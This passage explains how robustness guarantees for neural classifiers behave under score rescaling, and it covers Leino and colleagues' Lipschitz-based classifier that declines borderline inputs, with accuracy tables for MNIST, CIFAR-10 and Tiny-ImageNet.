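Like the difficulty-aware score, these guarantees can change when someone rescales a network's scores. With two classes, the probability of the top class is above 0.9 when the score difference exceeds ln 9 (about 2.20). The table applies this threshold to the square, with perturbations up to 0.1.

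| Score difference | Share of inputs exempt | One-sided version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(x₁ − 0.5) | 100% | Holds, but is empty | Holds, but is empty |
| 20(x₁ − 0.5) | 22% | Holds | Holds |
| 40(x₁ − 0.5) | 11% | Fails | Holds |
| 80(x₁ − 0.5) | 5.5% | Fails | Fails |

All four classifiers have the same boundary, so a developer could pass either test by lowering the network's confidence. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that a network can be safe merely because its confidence is low. But they argue that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, and that other research already aims to make confidence match accuracy.

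Searching for the smallest δ solves part of the problem, because δ grows with the scores and the same inputs remain exempt. The share of test inputs below δ is therefore easier to interpret than δ itself, and a verifier's result should include it.

### Declining to answer

Leino and colleagues build the exemption into the classifier through the extra label described earlier. They require that nearby inputs never receive two different ordinary labels. If a network declines whenever its confidence is at or below a threshold, this requirement is the same as the symmetric one at that threshold.

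Their classifier decides when to decline by using Lipschitz constants instead of a fixed threshold. Let yᵢ be the score for class i and Kᵢ its Lipschitz constant under the L2 norm. The classifier gives the top class j as its answer only if

yⱼ > yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r

for every other class i. The right-hand side allows for the rival's score rising and the top score falling as fast as possible over a distance r, so the underlying network keeps its label within r of every answered input. Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the constants by ten, so rescaling doesn't change which inputs it declines.

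This rule keeps any two class regions at least 2r apart, with declined inputs between them. The distance between two differently labelled inputs is at least the sum of their radii, and every answered input has a radius of at least r under the underlying network.

In the uniform square, a classifier with r = 0.05 declines at least the 10 per cent of inputs within 0.05 of the boundary. If the data have gaps, the declined inputs can all lie in those gaps. In the earlier example with data from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4, a classifier can decline everything between 1 and 3 and still answer every input that occurs.

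On real images, the networks that Leino and colleagues trained declined to label a considerable number of inputs that they would have labelled correctly. The table gives percentages of test images, with the share declined in this way in the last column.

| Data | r (L2) | Correct without declining | Correct under attack | Answered correctly | Correct but declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 3.3 |
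| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 | 34.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 | 18.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 | 13.1 |

Some of these refusals are necessary. On CIFAR-10, an attack within the radius caused errors on 7.8 per cent of the test images, all correctly labelled before the attack, so the classifier has to decline them. It is unclear whether it has to decline the other 10.8 per cent, because the attack may have missed a perturbation or the Lipschitz bound may be too loose. Training for small Lipschitz constants also lowers accuracy before any refusals. An ordinary network of the same design labelled 85.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

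In return, certifying an input requires no search. The classifier computes its Lipschitz bound once after training, and certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set then took 0.4 seconds. The method also worked on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs for which one older certified training method needed too much memory.

Whether these exemptions are acceptable depends on the task. A person can look at a photograph that a classifier declines to classify, but a collision-avoidance system has to advise a pilot even in situations close to the boundary between two manoeuvres. Borderline inputs may also be common in use, and an attacker can submit them deliberately. Like a certificate for a single input, these guarantees do not show that the answers are correct.
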